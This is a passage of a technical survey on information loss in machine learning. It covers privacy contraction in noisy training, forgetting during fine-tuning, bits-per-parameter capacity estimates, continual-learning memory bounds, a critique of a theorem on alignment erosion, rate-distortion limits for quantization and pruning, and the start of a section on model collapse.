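With θ = 0.9973 and a record that appears in one batch in 1,000, this comes to 0.27. Someone choosing between the two versions of the record would be right at most 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and longer training wouldn't lower that limit.

### Losses that pull different histories together

The shape of the loss can also cause contraction. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2022) studies the same kind of training for convex losses, whose error surface is a single bowl without separate valleys. A loss is strongly convex if the bowl also curves upwards everywhere at some minimum rate m. In that case, when two runs start from different weights and see the same data, each step of a small enough size s multiplies the distance between their weights by at most 1 − sm.

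If sm is 0.01, the distance shrinks to about 0.00004 of its original size after 1,000 steps, and a little added noise hides the rest. Altschuler and Talwar write that movements from far enough in the past are "effectively 'erased'". Only about the last 1/(sm) steps still matter, apart from logarithmic factors, even without a bounded region. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, their result requires a bounded region, and the number of steps that matter grows in proportion to the number of training records.

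Language models don't have convex losses. Altschuler and Talwar call convexity too restrictive for deep networks, and they note that without it, two runs on either side of a ridge between valleys can move apart. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) built a small example in which such a separation preserves information indefinitely. They used k-means, a method that sorts data into a chosen number of groups, to sort three clusters of points into two groups. One outlying point determined which neighbour the middle cluster joined, and no amount of later data reversed this. An observer who saw only the final grouping could tell with 97% accuracy whether the outlier had been in the data.

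For training with added noise, *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a non-convex loss for which the final model reveals as much about the training data as the theoretical limit for all the intermediate models combined, so no theorem can guarantee that information fades for every loss function. Fading can still be guaranteed without convexity under extra conditions. Asoodeh and Diaz do this by capping the size of gradients, adding Gaussian noise and keeping the weights in a bounded region. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, also work in a bounded region and require only that the gradient not change too abruptly from one point to the next. But without the steady pull of a bowl-shaped loss, Asoodeh and Diaz's guarantee depends on the ratio D/σ, which implies enormous half-lives for a large model.

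### Ordinary fine-tuning

Unlike training for privacy, ordinary fine-tuning doesn't deliberately add noise, and each step is deterministic once the starting weights, data and random choices are fixed. He, Yu and Goldfeld (2024) note in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that the coefficient "degenerates to 1" without randomness, though their chain runs through a network's layers rather than training steps. If a step sends different weights to different results, it preserves all the information. Rounding merges some weights, but its coefficient is still 1 unless it merges all of them, because weights that round to different values remain fully distinguishable. The strong inequality then gives no tighter bound than the ordinary one, so any argument that rounding must do harm needs a different basis.

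Jagielski and colleagues tested the deterministic case on a small image classifier with a fixed order of batches. An observer who knew the training data and the order could rerun the training with and without a given example and compare the results. The observer could still identify examples from the fifth pass through the data with 97% accuracy after 95 more passes. Without that knowledge, the observer's success fell steadily even though the traces were still in the weights, because reading them required reconstructing the training.

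Shuffling acts as noise to anyone who doesn't know the order of the examples, but not necessarily like Gaussian noise. If two starting models never arrive at exactly the same weights, whatever order each is trained in, Dobrushin's coefficient is still 1. For the simple task of estimating an average, Jagielski and colleagues prove that random sampling reduces the influence of the first example. Their bound on the remaining difference shrinks as 1/k after k further steps, so halving it requires doubling k, which is much slower than geometric decay.

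Ordinary training also lacks the bounded region. Number formats limit how large a weight can be, but that limit is so far above the values weights actually take that D/σ would be immense. Without a bounded region, Gaussian noise can have a coefficient of 1 even if the average size of the signal is limited. Polyanskiy and Wu explain that information can still shrink in that case, though not by any fixed fraction, and describe curves that track this loss.

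Fine-tuning can still erase information when no theorem requires it to. Jagielski and colleagues planted strings of random tokens in the training data of a language model with 110 million parameters, then continued training it on ordinary text. Within 10,000 steps, the model made the strings no easier to guess than chance. In a speech recognition model, planted phrases became about 330 times harder to guess over the first 10,000 steps without them. Repetition slowed the forgetting. On a large image dataset, examples seen ten times in one batch were easier to detect after 20,000 steps than examples seen once were after 200.

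The memory that faded in these tests was of particular examples, most of them meaningless by design. Losing it need not hurt performance on new data. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) proves that for any learning method that memorizes its examples, there is another that doesn't memorize them and has a comparable generalization error, which is the gap between performance on training data and on unseen data. A small gap doesn't guarantee high accuracy, but the result is a reason not to treat every forgotten example as damage.

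Facts and skills, unlike random strings, also tend to reappear in later training data. A new batch of news articles repeatedly mentions that Paris is the capital of France, and developers often mix in old data deliberately. When a fact reappears, it can affect the later weights through the new data as well as through the earlier weights, so the chain that the theorem needs no longer holds for that fact. The chain holds best for something that appeared once in earlier training and is absent from the new data.

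## Theorems on limited capacity and what new training displaces

A model can also lose information because its weights run out of capacity. The proof requires only counting and makes no assumption about noise, so it covers ordinary fine-tuning as well as noisy training.

### The counting argument

Weights that hold C bits can be in at most 2^C states, and there are 2^n possible strings of n independent bits. If n is larger than C, some strings must share a state, and nobody can tell from the weights alone which of those strings was stored. A model with room for 10 bits therefore can't reliably store the answers to 11 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

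It can still get most of them right. Ann's report in the earlier example was right nine times in ten and carried 0.531 bits about a fair coin. In general, an answer that is wrong with probability D carries 1 − h(D) bits, where h(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. Getting n random facts right except for a fraction D takes at least n(1 − h(D)) bits, so the lowest possible error rate is the D that solves

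1 − h(D) = C/n.

With twice as many facts as bits, C/n is 0.5 and D is 11%. No training method can do better on average.

| Random facts per bit of capacity | Lowest possible error rate | Error rate if the model stores C facts and guesses the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 11% | 25% |
| 4 | 21% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 32% | 45% |

Slightly overloading a model adds few errors if the model uses its capacity efficiently. The bound also does not determine which facts the model gets wrong. A full model that trains on new facts may lose old ones, or it may keep the old ones and learn the new ones badly.

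Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, prove a more detailed version of the bound for facts such as a person's date of birth. They point out that the bound has to be an average over random datasets, because for one fixed dataset a designer could build all the answers into the architecture and need no trainable weights.

Structured knowledge can take up less capacity than the number of answers suggests, because many answers can follow from one rule. The multiplication table up to 999 × 999 has almost a million entries, but a short program produces them all. Only the independent information in the answers uses up capacity. In the artificial biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li used, each person works in the city where their employer has its headquarters. A model that knows each person's employer and each employer's headquarters needs no extra bits to store where people work.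 Further training can even free up capacity if it leads the model to replace memorized cases with the rule behind them.

### Estimates of bits per parameter

The 16 bits commonly used to store each parameter, or weight, are only an upper limit on what training can put there.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimated usable capacity by generating biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, with randomly chosen details such as birth date, university and employer. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on these texts and calculated from the models' errors how many bits of the random facts they had learned. When training presented each fact 1,000 times, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 presentations, the maximum was about 1 bit per parameter. Models that needed no more than 1.8 bits per parameter to store their whole dataset learned it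 almost perfectly, so limited capacity had little effect until the models were nearly full.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings instead of sentences. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 704 bits and no pattern to learn. They measured memorization by how much a trained model could compress the strings. As the dataset grew, memorization rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra storage went unused.

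Morris and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, since training may not find the weights that store the most. The two estimates also measure different things. A model that learns facts from English sentences must use some capacity for the sentences and must connect each fact to a name. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 to 0.83 when it applied the method of Morris and colleagues to small models learning random labels. No single constant applies to every model, kind of data and training procedure. Quantization can lower the figure further, as later experiments show.

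Morris and colleagues got different results with real text than with random strings. Their models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full. As the dataset grew beyond that point, the models retained less about particular passages and predicted unseen text better. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for every example has to share information between examples, which leads it to general patterns. If so, the lack of capacity both removes detail and improves performance. But these models could return to all their data throughout training, whereas a model trained in a series of separate updates cannot.

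### A budget for repeated updates

These estimates can be used to calculate roughly when updates start to compete for capacity. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters holds 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. If 10% of that is free, updates that each add 50 million independent bits fill the remaining 360 million bits in about seven rounds. At 2 bits per parameter, the same 10% is only 200 million bits, which fills in four rounds.

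From then on, to store a new batch in full, the model must lose as much information as the batch adds. Each batch takes up 1.4% of the model's capacity, so if the losses fall at random on everything in the weights, half of the original contents remain after about 50 more rounds.

Fifty million independent bits is a very large update, though. Apart from the name, each person in Allen-Zhu and Li's dataset has 47.6 bits of random facts, so the update is equivalent to memorizing the facts for about a million new people. A fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, each with 100 bits of new facts, contains only a million bits. It would take 360 such sets to fill the same gap.

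The assumption of 10% free space is harder to defend. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 the size of that text, so it may have no unused capacity. New facts would then have to replace something from the first update on, but the model would also contain a lot of detail that no user would miss.

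What a model keeps depends on its capacity, but also on how often developers present each fact and whether they label useful text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, models stored 20 times less useful knowledge at 100 presentations per fact, but only 1.3 times less at 1,000. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the factor at 100 presentations from 20 to 2. Experiments discussed later examine models trained close to saturation, where capacity is scarce.

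### Memory for tasks that arrive in sequence

Continual learning means learning a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022) proves a lower bound on the memory this can require. The learner can take any number of examples from each task, but once it moves on, it keeps only what is in its memory. At the end, it has to label examples from every task with an error rate of at most ε.

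Let k be the number of tasks and b the number of bits needed to describe one example. The remaining quantity, d, measures how varied the possible rules are. It is based on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible combination. Chen and colleagues show that for some families of rules, any learner that makes a single pass through the tasks needs memory of at least a constant times

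kdb/ε.

Doubling the number of tasks then doubles the memory needed, even though one rule in the family fits all the tasks.

A simplified version of their proof shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a learner sees valid ticket numbers for 100 theatres, one theatre per task. So far it could answer "valid" to everything and never be wrong. In the last task, it receives many invalid numbers for one theatre, chosen at random, and must tell that theatre's valid tickets from the invalid ones. Because it couldn't know which theatre would be chosen, it must either have kept information about the tickets for all 100 or now store a long list of invalid numbers, which takes about as much memory.

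Chen and colleagues conclude that avoiding forgetting essentially requires a new device for each task. The theorem supports this only for the hard families they construct. Ordinary tasks share vocabulary, grammar and facts, and a later task rarely depends on arbitrary details of an earlier one that seemed useless at the time. The theorem also doesn't show that a particular model is too small for the next ten updates, because it gives memory growth only up to a constant.

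The paper's second result shows that the memory requirement depends heavily on how many passes the learner gets. If the learner can go through the whole series c times, memory proportional to (k/ε)^(2/c) · db is enough, apart from slower-growing factors. With 100 tasks and an error rate of 1%, k/ε is 10,000. The multiplier on db is then at least on the order of 10,000 for one pass in the worst case, but about 100 for four passes and 10 for eight. The method requires that the learner be allowed to produce a final rule outside the original family, as neural networks can.

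Developers who keep old data can revisit it in much the same way, a method known as replay. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that replay may be the most promising approach, although they judged no method particularly successful at the time. They also note that robots and self-driving cars often return to similar environments anyway.

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, call an algorithm optimal if, for any sequence of tasks, its weights after each task still meet a chosen standard on all the tasks so far. The standard could be an average error below 5%. Each task has a set of weight settings that meet the standard, and the algorithm must keep its weights in the overlap of these sets.

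Suppose a model has only one weight. Any value from 0 to 10 works for the first task, and any value from 5 to 20 works for the second, so a weight of 7 satisfies both. The third task needs a value from 8 to 30. An algorithm that stores only the current weight has enough information to raise it to at least 8, but not to keep it at or below 10. To be safe against every possible third task, the algorithm has to store the whole overlap between the first two ranges, from 5 to 10.

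Knoblauch and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, optimal continual learning algorithms generally need what they call perfect memory of the past. They also prove that optimal continual learning is generally NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. In their view, the need for memory explains why replay generally outperforms methods that only discourage changes to the weights.

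Perfect memory can require little storage. In the example, two numbers describe the overlap after any number of tasks, as long as the acceptable values for each task form a single interval. Overlaps with complicated shapes take more storage, and the definition lets a researcher restrict which tasks may occur. Memory here also includes anything the algorithm carries forward alongside the weights, such as old examples on a disk. The theorem therefore gives developers who keep an archive a reason to use it.

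### Fine-tuning as a competition for slots

Majumdar makes a more direct claim about language models, calling catastrophic forgetting (a severe drop in performance on earlier tasks) the "necessary cost" of how fine-tuning reallocates their capacity.

In his account, a model has room for M "modes", which are patterns in how the words of an answer depend on one another. Before fine-tuning, it represents the M modes that matter most across all its tasks, and afterwards the M that matter most to the new task. Losing modes hurts performance on an older task, though the modes that replace them may improve it.

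His Proposition 14 relates the damage to ρ, which measures how similar the two tasks' patterns of dependence are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The loss on the older task supposedly scales with √(1 − ρ²), which is 1 for unrelated tasks, 0.44 when ρ is 0.9, and 0.14 when ρ is 0.99.

The proof assumes much of what it needs to show. The model starts with every slot full, and fine-tuning then refills all of them as if the older tasks no longer mattered. Suppose instead that a model has four slots and uses three, for modes A, B and C. If a new task needs A and D, D can take the empty slot and no mode has to be removed. With only three slots, D has to replace B or C, but the other can stay. Majumdar's procedure may replace that one too, with a mode that makes almost no difference to the new task.

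His final inequality also points the wrong way for his conclusion. It has the form

loss on the older task ≤ bound,

and a model that forgets nothing satisfies it. Proving a necessary cost would take a lower bound above zero. His own calculation of the loss subtracts the benefit of the incoming modes from the damage done by the outgoing ones, so the result can be zero or even negative. In addition, the proof reaches the factor √(1 − ρ²) only when M is large compared with the number of modes that matter to the new task. A model with that much room has the least need to drop anything.

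The bound misses an important kind of forgetting, even as an upper limit. The measure ρ compares how words in an answer depend on one another, but doesn't account for which answers are correct. Swapping "yes" and "no" throughout a task's answers leaves these dependencies unchanged, so ρ is 1 and the formula predicts almost no forgetting. But a model fine-tuned on the swapped answers would start getting the original questions wrong.

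### The elasticity theorem

Alignment training teaches a model to behave as people intend, for instance by refusing dangerous requests. It usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns from a large amount of general text. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues at Peking University argue that later fine-tuning erodes alignment much faster than it erodes what the model learned in pretraining. They call this tendency to return to pretrained behavior elasticity.

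The theorem by Ji and colleagues treats a model as a program that compresses several datasets with one shared code. The better a model predicts a text, the more it can compress that text, so a dataset's compressed length measures the model's error on it. Suppose D₁ is a large dataset, such as the pretraining text, D₂ is a much smaller one, such as the alignment examples, and D₃ is a still smaller addition. Ji and colleagues conclude that as D₃ grows, the model gets worse on both D₁ and D₂, and that the effect on D₂ is greater by a factor of roughly k = |D₁|/|D₂|. If there is a thousand times as much pretraining text as alignment data, the model gets worse on the alignment data about a thousand times as fast as on the pretraining text.

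The result depends on several simplifying assumptions:

- All text consists of 0s and 1s, which form a branching tree of possible sequences. The model learns the tree's probabilities perfectly down to some depth and nothing below it.
- The probabilities at the ends of the branches follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few values are very large and most are small. Every dataset has the same distribution, and the datasets are independent of one another.
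- The model trains on all three datasets together.

Developers train on the three datasets in sequence, with alignment after pretraining and further fine-tuning after both, rather than on all three together. With 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 10 million tokens of alignment data, k would be 1.5 million, and a code fitted to the combined data would hardly reflect the alignment examples. Alignment training changes behaviour as much as it does partly because it comes after pretraining. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the main limitation of their theory.

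The paper's text also contradicts its formula for the "normalized compression rate" of a dataset, which is log M minus the dataset's compression rate, where M is the number of end points in its tree. A lower compression rate means a shorter code, so a higher normalized rate should mean better compression, but the text states the opposite. Under the theorem, the normalized rates of both datasets rise, which means the model improves on both according to the formula but gets worse according to the text.

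Neither reading can be right. Before D₃ arrives, the shared code is the best possible one for D₁ and D₂ combined. A very small step away from an optimum leaves the total length unchanged to a first approximation, so

|D₁| × (change per token in D₁) + |D₂| × (change per token in D₂) = 0.

If one dataset's code gets longer, the other's must get shorter. The proof gives both changes the same sign because it drops a term for D₂'s share of the mixture, even though that term is as large as the difference it then calculates. With the term restored, the theorem's assumptions imply that D₂ compresses slightly better and D₁ slightly worse. Adding an unrelated third dataset weakens the dominance of D₁, which helps D₂, the small dataset that D₁ had crowded out.

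The factor k still applies after the correction, and it no longer depends on the Pareto assumption. If k is 1,000 and the code for the alignment data gets longer by 0.1 bits per token, the code for the pretraining text gets shorter by only 0.0001 bits per token. A small dataset is therefore much more sensitive to a change in the mixture than a large one, but whether its code gets longer or shorter depends on what the new data contains. Harmful answers would move the model away from its alignment data, while more examples of good behaviour would move it closer.

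Ji and colleagues also ran experiments, which don't depend on the proof. In one set, they fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved versions at successive stages. They then trained later versions to imitate the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions to imitate those of later ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny. The two directions used different answers as targets, so part of the gap may be due to the earlier answers being easier to predict.

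Another set of experiments tested how fast further training undoes fine-tuning. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, and Llama2-7B were first trained on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, which were either favourable film reviews or safe answers to risky questions. They were then trained on 100 to 2,000 negative examples, which were unfavourable reviews or unsafe answers. Models that had seen more positive examples started out better but fell faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, and the initial drop was steeper in models with more parameters or more pretraining.

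Lack of room probably didn't cause these losses. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 3 gigabytes, and a few thousand short examples take up almost none of that. Larger models have more room, yet they lost the positive behaviour faster at the start. The negative examples taught the opposite response to the same kind of prompt, so the two sets conflicted regardless of capacity. Ji and colleagues found the same elasticity when they reversed the order for the film reviews, training on negative examples first.

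## Theorems on the least loss that compressing a model must cause

The counting argument limits how many unrelated facts a given number of bits can hold. But weights are numbers, and storing a number in fewer bits usually preserves its approximate value. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that covers approximate storage, gives the smallest average error that any method can achieve with a given number of bits.

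### The rate-distortion function

Let W be a weight and Ŵ the approximation that a program rebuilds from the compressed file. The distortion, D, is the average error between them, for example the average squared difference. The rate-distortion function is

R(D) = the minimum of I(W;Ŵ) over all compression methods with average distortion at most D.

No method can reach distortion D with fewer than R(D) bits per weight, and some method comes as close as desired if it compresses long blocks of weights together. For squared error and weights that follow a bell curve with variance σ², the function is R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D), which rearranges to

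D = σ² · 2^(−2R).

Each bit removed therefore multiplies the least possible squared error by four. Going from 8 bits to 4 multiplies it by 256, and the typical error (its square root) by 16.

| Bits per weight | Least squared error, as a share of σ² | Typical error, as a share of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0015% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 6% |
| 2 | 6% | 25% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% |

Compressing numbers one at a time leaves more error than this minimum. *Successive Refinement of Information* (Equitz and Cover, 1991) gives the example of a single normally distributed number stored in one bit. The best use of that bit is to record whether the number is positive or negative, which leaves a squared error of 36% of σ² instead of 25%.

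Unlike the data processing inequality, this bound is above zero, so some loss is certain if each weight has endless digits, as the formula assumes. The weights of a released model have only a few digits. *WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Llama-3 models use 16 bits per weight, with an entropy of only about 10.5 bits. A developer could therefore shrink those files by about a third without loss, and loss becomes unavoidable only somewhere below 10.5 bits per weight.

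### Error in the weights and error on the task

Users don't see the weights, so what matters is how an error in them changes the model's answers. Training ends near a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss on the training data. At such a point the loss surface has no slope, and a small change δ in the weights raises the loss by roughly

½ δᵀHδ.

H is the Hessian, a table of numbers that describe how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. If each weight affects the loss separately, the formula becomes half the sum of each weight's curvature times its squared error. An error of 0.1 then raises the loss by 0.5 in a weight with a curvature of 100, but by only 0.00005 in a weight with a curvature of 0.01.

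Some changes to a model's weights don't affect its loss at all. If a developer doubles all the weights feeding into a ReLU unit and halves the weights on its output, the network computes exactly what it did before, even though many of its weights have changed a lot. This change would be serious damage if judged by a bound on weight error.

The approximation holds only for small changes to the weights. H describes the loss only on the data used to calculate it, so a change that barely affects the loss on one task can affect it much more on another.

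### Lower bounds for networks

*Rate Distortion For Model Compression* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2019) defines distortion by the model's output. For a model that predicts a number, distortion is the average squared difference between the original model's output and the compressed model's. For a model that chooses among categories, it can be the KL divergence between the probabilities the two models assign to those categories. Both definitions measure how much the compressed model's output differs from the original's, so correcting one of the original's mistakes still counts as distortion.

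Gao and colleagues prove a lower bound on R(D) for models in general, but evaluating it requires the joint entropy of all the weights. The number of samples needed to estimate that entropy grows exponentially with the number of weights, so estimating it is infeasible for a model with billions of them. For a linear model, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, the bound becomes a simple formula. They also describe a compressor that attains this bound if the weights follow a bell curve and the inputs are uncorrelated.

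The best compressor gives more bits to weights whose inputs are usually large. Suppose a model has two weights, A and B, each with a variance of 1. The average squared input is 100 for A and 1 for B, so the average squared output is 101. If the developer accepts an average squared output error of 2, the way to use the fewest bits is to store A in 3.3 bits and drop B, which each contribute 1 to the error. Dividing the same 3.3 bits equally between A and B gives an error of 10.1, about five times as much.

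Gao and colleagues prove a weaker result for nonlinear networks. Their theorem covers what they call a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, although their formula describes a single ReLU unit with normally distributed inputs. They show that if a compressor minimizes a quadratic approximation of the error and meets one further condition, it also minimizes the true output error among compressors of the same kind. This result helps a developer choose between methods, but it does not establish how much loss must remain.

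Lifar and colleagues extend the linear result to the layers of a language model, where most weights sit in large tables that multiply the layer's inputs. They allow for correlated inputs and compare the theoretical limit with GPTQ, the method that von Rad and colleagues used on Llama-3.1-8B. GPTQ rounds a table one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to offset the errors made so far. It uses the same number of bits for every column, and Lifar and colleagues prove that this can leave it arbitrarily far from the limit. Their method, WaterSIC, varies the number of bits from column to column. When the number of bits is high, it stays within 0.255 bits per weight of the limit, so its squared error is at most 42% above the minimum.

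GPTQ seems to perform better on real layers than in the worst case. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026), in *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II*, calculated its performance from the inputs to layers of Llama-3-8B. After a random rotation of the weights, GPTQ comes within about 0.1 bits of WaterSIC, depending on the type of layer. *How Much Does Random Rotation Help GPTQ?* (2026) also describes the gap on real layers as small. Both analyses apply at high bit counts per weight, so they don't settle what happens at 2 or 3 bits.

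These calculations model the weights as independent draws from a bell curve, which Lifar and colleagues call "certainly not a precise model". They also minimize the error in each layer's output separately, but a small error in one layer may grow or shrink as it passes through the rest of the network.

### Averages and particular tasks

A rate-distortion bound applies to an average over many possible models. Gao and colleagues concede that a developer compresses one particular model, once, so there is no distribution of weights to average over. The bound can fail for that one model because a designer can build its weights into the compression scheme beforehand. Allen-Zhu and Li made the same point about a single fixed dataset. Even without the weights built in, a compressor can beat the bound if it finds regularities in the model that the assumed distribution leaves out.

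The bound also describes the loss from the best possible compressor. A poor compressor can cause far more loss than the theorem requires, so we can infer little from a badly damaged compressed model about whether the damage was necessary.

The error is also averaged over inputs. Methods like GPTQ estimate which inputs are strong from a sample of text called calibration data. In the two-weight example, the solution with the least error drops B and leaves a total error of about 2% of the squared output. Suppose that one request in a thousand belongs to a task in which B's input is the strong one, with an average square of 100, and A's is weak. The error on that task is 99%, but the average over all requests rises only from 2.0% to 2.1%. A compressed model can therefore be very close to the theoretical limit and still be useless for a task that a few of its users need.

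### The case for pruning

Isik, Weissman and No (2022) argue in *An Information-Theoretic Justification for Model Pruning* that the best possible compressor must set some weights to exactly zero, even though this looks cruder than rounding them.

They reject the bell-curve assumption. In several image-recognition networks, they found that a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, fits the weights better once each layer has been put on a common scale. They measure distortion by the average absolute error. With m for the average absolute size of a weight, the rate-distortion function in bits is

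R(D) = log₂(m/D),

so each bit removed doubles the absolute error. In the optimal reconstruction, a fraction (D/m)² of the weights is exactly zero. A compressor that never produces zeros must spend more bits than necessary for the same error.

The optimal share of weights to set to zero depends heavily on the number of bits per weight. It is 0.4% at 4 bits and 25% at 1 bit, and it reaches 50% only at half a bit. The theorem therefore supports heavy pruning when a developer wants an extremely small file, but it gives no reason to remove half the weights of a model and keep the rest at 16 bits.

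Isik and colleagues also connect weight error to output error. For a fully connected network, they prove that the change in output is at most the sum of the layers' relative errors, multiplied by the product of the layers' norms (a norm measures how much a layer can amplify its input). With ten layers and a 1% error in each, the output can change by at most a tenth of the largest output those norms allow. Actual outputs are usually much smaller than this, so the bound is loose. It is also only an upper limit, so the minimum weight error set by the rate-distortion function does not imply a minimum change in the output.

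Their pruning algorithm starts from a network of zeros and adds the largest weights first. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the image classifier VGG-16 reached 92.6% accuracy with 93% of its weights removed, and 85.0% with 99.9% removed. But the program retrained the network between rounds of pruning, so these scores reflect both pruning and further learning from the training data. The loss from pruning alone could be much larger.

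### Lower error after compression

Generalization error is the gap between a model's error on unseen data and its error on the training data. Compression normally raises the training error, but *Information-Theoretic Understanding of Population Risk Improvement with Model Compression* (Bu, Gao and colleagues, 2019) shows how it can reduce the generalization error by more, which lowers the error on unseen data.

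They start from the data processing inequality. If the compressor looks only at the trained weights, the compressed weights hold no more information about the training data than the original ones did. They also hold no more than the number of bits in the compressed file. An earlier theorem limits the generalization error by the information that weights carry about their training examples:

generalization error ≤ √(2s²I/n),

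where n is the number of examples, I is the information in natural units (1 bit is 0.69 of them), and s measures how widely the loss varies. With 10,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, a model described in 1,000 bits has a gap of at most 0.19. Describing it in 250 bits lowers that limit to 0.09. The inequality that the strong claim uses to predict decline thus gives a better guarantee here.

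A smaller upper limit on the gap doesn't prove that the gap itself shrinks, so Bu and colleagues tested an example. They fitted a linear model with 50 weights to only 80 noisy data points. Their formulas give an average squared error of about 0.4 on the training data and 2.7 on new data, where even a perfect model would have an error of 1. They then sorted the weights into groups and replaced each weight with the average of its group. The compressed model made smaller errors on new data than the original. It did best with two groups, partly because they had chosen true weights that two values could approximate well.

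They found the same effect in image classifiers trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, averaging over 50 models. They had cut the training data to 10% and 20% of the usual amount, which encourages overfitting. A model that has overfitted a small fine-tuning set might gain from compression for the same reason. A model that hardly overfits has little to gain, and compression may only increase its training error.

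### Compressing more than once

Loss over a model's lifetime is inevitable only if the damage from separate compressions adds up. Rounding weights to the same grid again does no further damage. A weight of 0.3742 becomes 0.37 the first time and is still 0.37 after a hundred more passes.

A developer might instead compress a model to 8 bits this year and to 4 bits the next. Equitz and Cover studied the reverse process, called successive refinement, in which a sender transmits a rough description and later adds detail. They asked when both the rough version and the detailed version can be as good as if the sender had aimed for that version alone. This is possible exactly when the best descriptions can form a Markov chain

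original → detailed description → rough description,

so that someone could produce the rough one from the detailed one without going back to the original. The condition holds for bell-curve numbers with squared error, for Laplace numbers with absolute error, and for symbols from a finite set when all mistakes count equally. In those cases the first 4 of the 8 bits can already be the best possible 4-bit description. Next year's developer deletes the other half and ends up with a squared error of 0.4% of σ², the same as from compressing the original directly.

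This result depends on coding long blocks of weights together. Equitz and Cover show that for a single number drawn from a bell curve, the best rounding to eight levels does not subdivide the best rounding to four. They also construct a source with three possible values for which some pairs of stages cause extra loss, however long the blocks are.

Ordinary rounding in stages can also do some harm. For example, 1.46 rounds to 1, but if a program first rounds it to 1.5, the next rounding takes it to 2. If each grid keeps every second point of the previous one, the total error is always less than one step of the final grid, compared with at most half a step for direct rounding. The number of rounds is also limited, because a 16-bit weight that loses one bit per round has only one bit left after 15 rounds.

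Errors do accumulate when the weights or the grid move between passes. Suppose a developer rounds a model, fine-tunes the rounded copy, rounds the result, and keeps going. If each round of training moves the weights by amounts unrelated to the grid, each rounding error is equally likely to lie anywhere between half a step down and half a step up. With a step of Δ, the variance of such an error is Δ²/12, which Ordentlich and Polyanskiy use as well. Independent errors add their variances, so after n passes the variance is

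nΔ²/12.

With Δ = 0.01, the typical error grows from 0.003 after one pass to 0.03 after 100 passes and 0.3 after 10,000.

Under the second-order approximation, the expected rise in the loss is half the sum of the curvatures times nΔ²/12. If the curvatures add up to 1,000, the expected rise is 0.004 after one pass and 0.42 after a hundred. The strong claim describes this case accurately, because the expected rise grows in proportion to the number of updates.

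That result assumes that the training between passes never corrects earlier errors. Training on data for the same task pushes the weights back in directions where the loss curves steeply. If each round halves the error left in such a direction before the next rounding, the typical error there settles at about 0.0033, however many passes follow. Errors would then keep growing mainly along flat directions, where they do little harm to that task. Other tasks may depend on those directions, and training on the new data would not correct the errors that harm them.

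Rounding errors that aren't independent can also add up to a larger total than independent ones would. Suppose each round of training raises a weight of 0.37 by 0.003, and rounding to two decimals then returns it to 0.37. After a hundred rounds, the weight should be 0.67 but is still 0.37. The error is 0.30, ten times what the formula for independent errors predicts. The old information is intact in this case, but the model can't learn anything that requires small steps.

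Both kinds of accumulation come from starting each release from the rounded weights of the previous one. If a developer instead keeps training an unrounded copy and rounds a fresh copy of it for each release, the typical rounding error is 0.003 in the hundredth release, the same as in the first.

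## Theory and experiments on models trained on their own output

A series of models, each trained on text from the one before, is closer to a true Markov chain than fine-tuning or compression is. Each model starts from random weights and trains only on a finite sample of its predecessor's output, so all its information about the original human text comes through that sample. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves the Markov property for an idealized version of this process. Researchers use "model collapse" to mean the loss of variety and accuracy that results from the process.

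Developers rarely run the loop in this pure form. They may start from pretrained weights, keep old training text or discard bad samples, and each of these gives the new model information beyond the previous model's output. The theory and the experiments disagree mainly because they allow different sources of this extra information.

### The simplest collapse

Suppose the original data follows a bell curve with variance σ². A program draws n numbers from it, calculates their mean and variance, draws n new numbers from a bell curve with that mean and variance, and repeats the process using the new numbers.

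The average squared distance of the n numbers from the true mean is σ², in expectation. But the program doesn't know the true mean and measures distances from the sample's own mean, which misses the true one by an average squared amount of σ²/n. The fitted variance is too small by exactly that amount, so

expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance.

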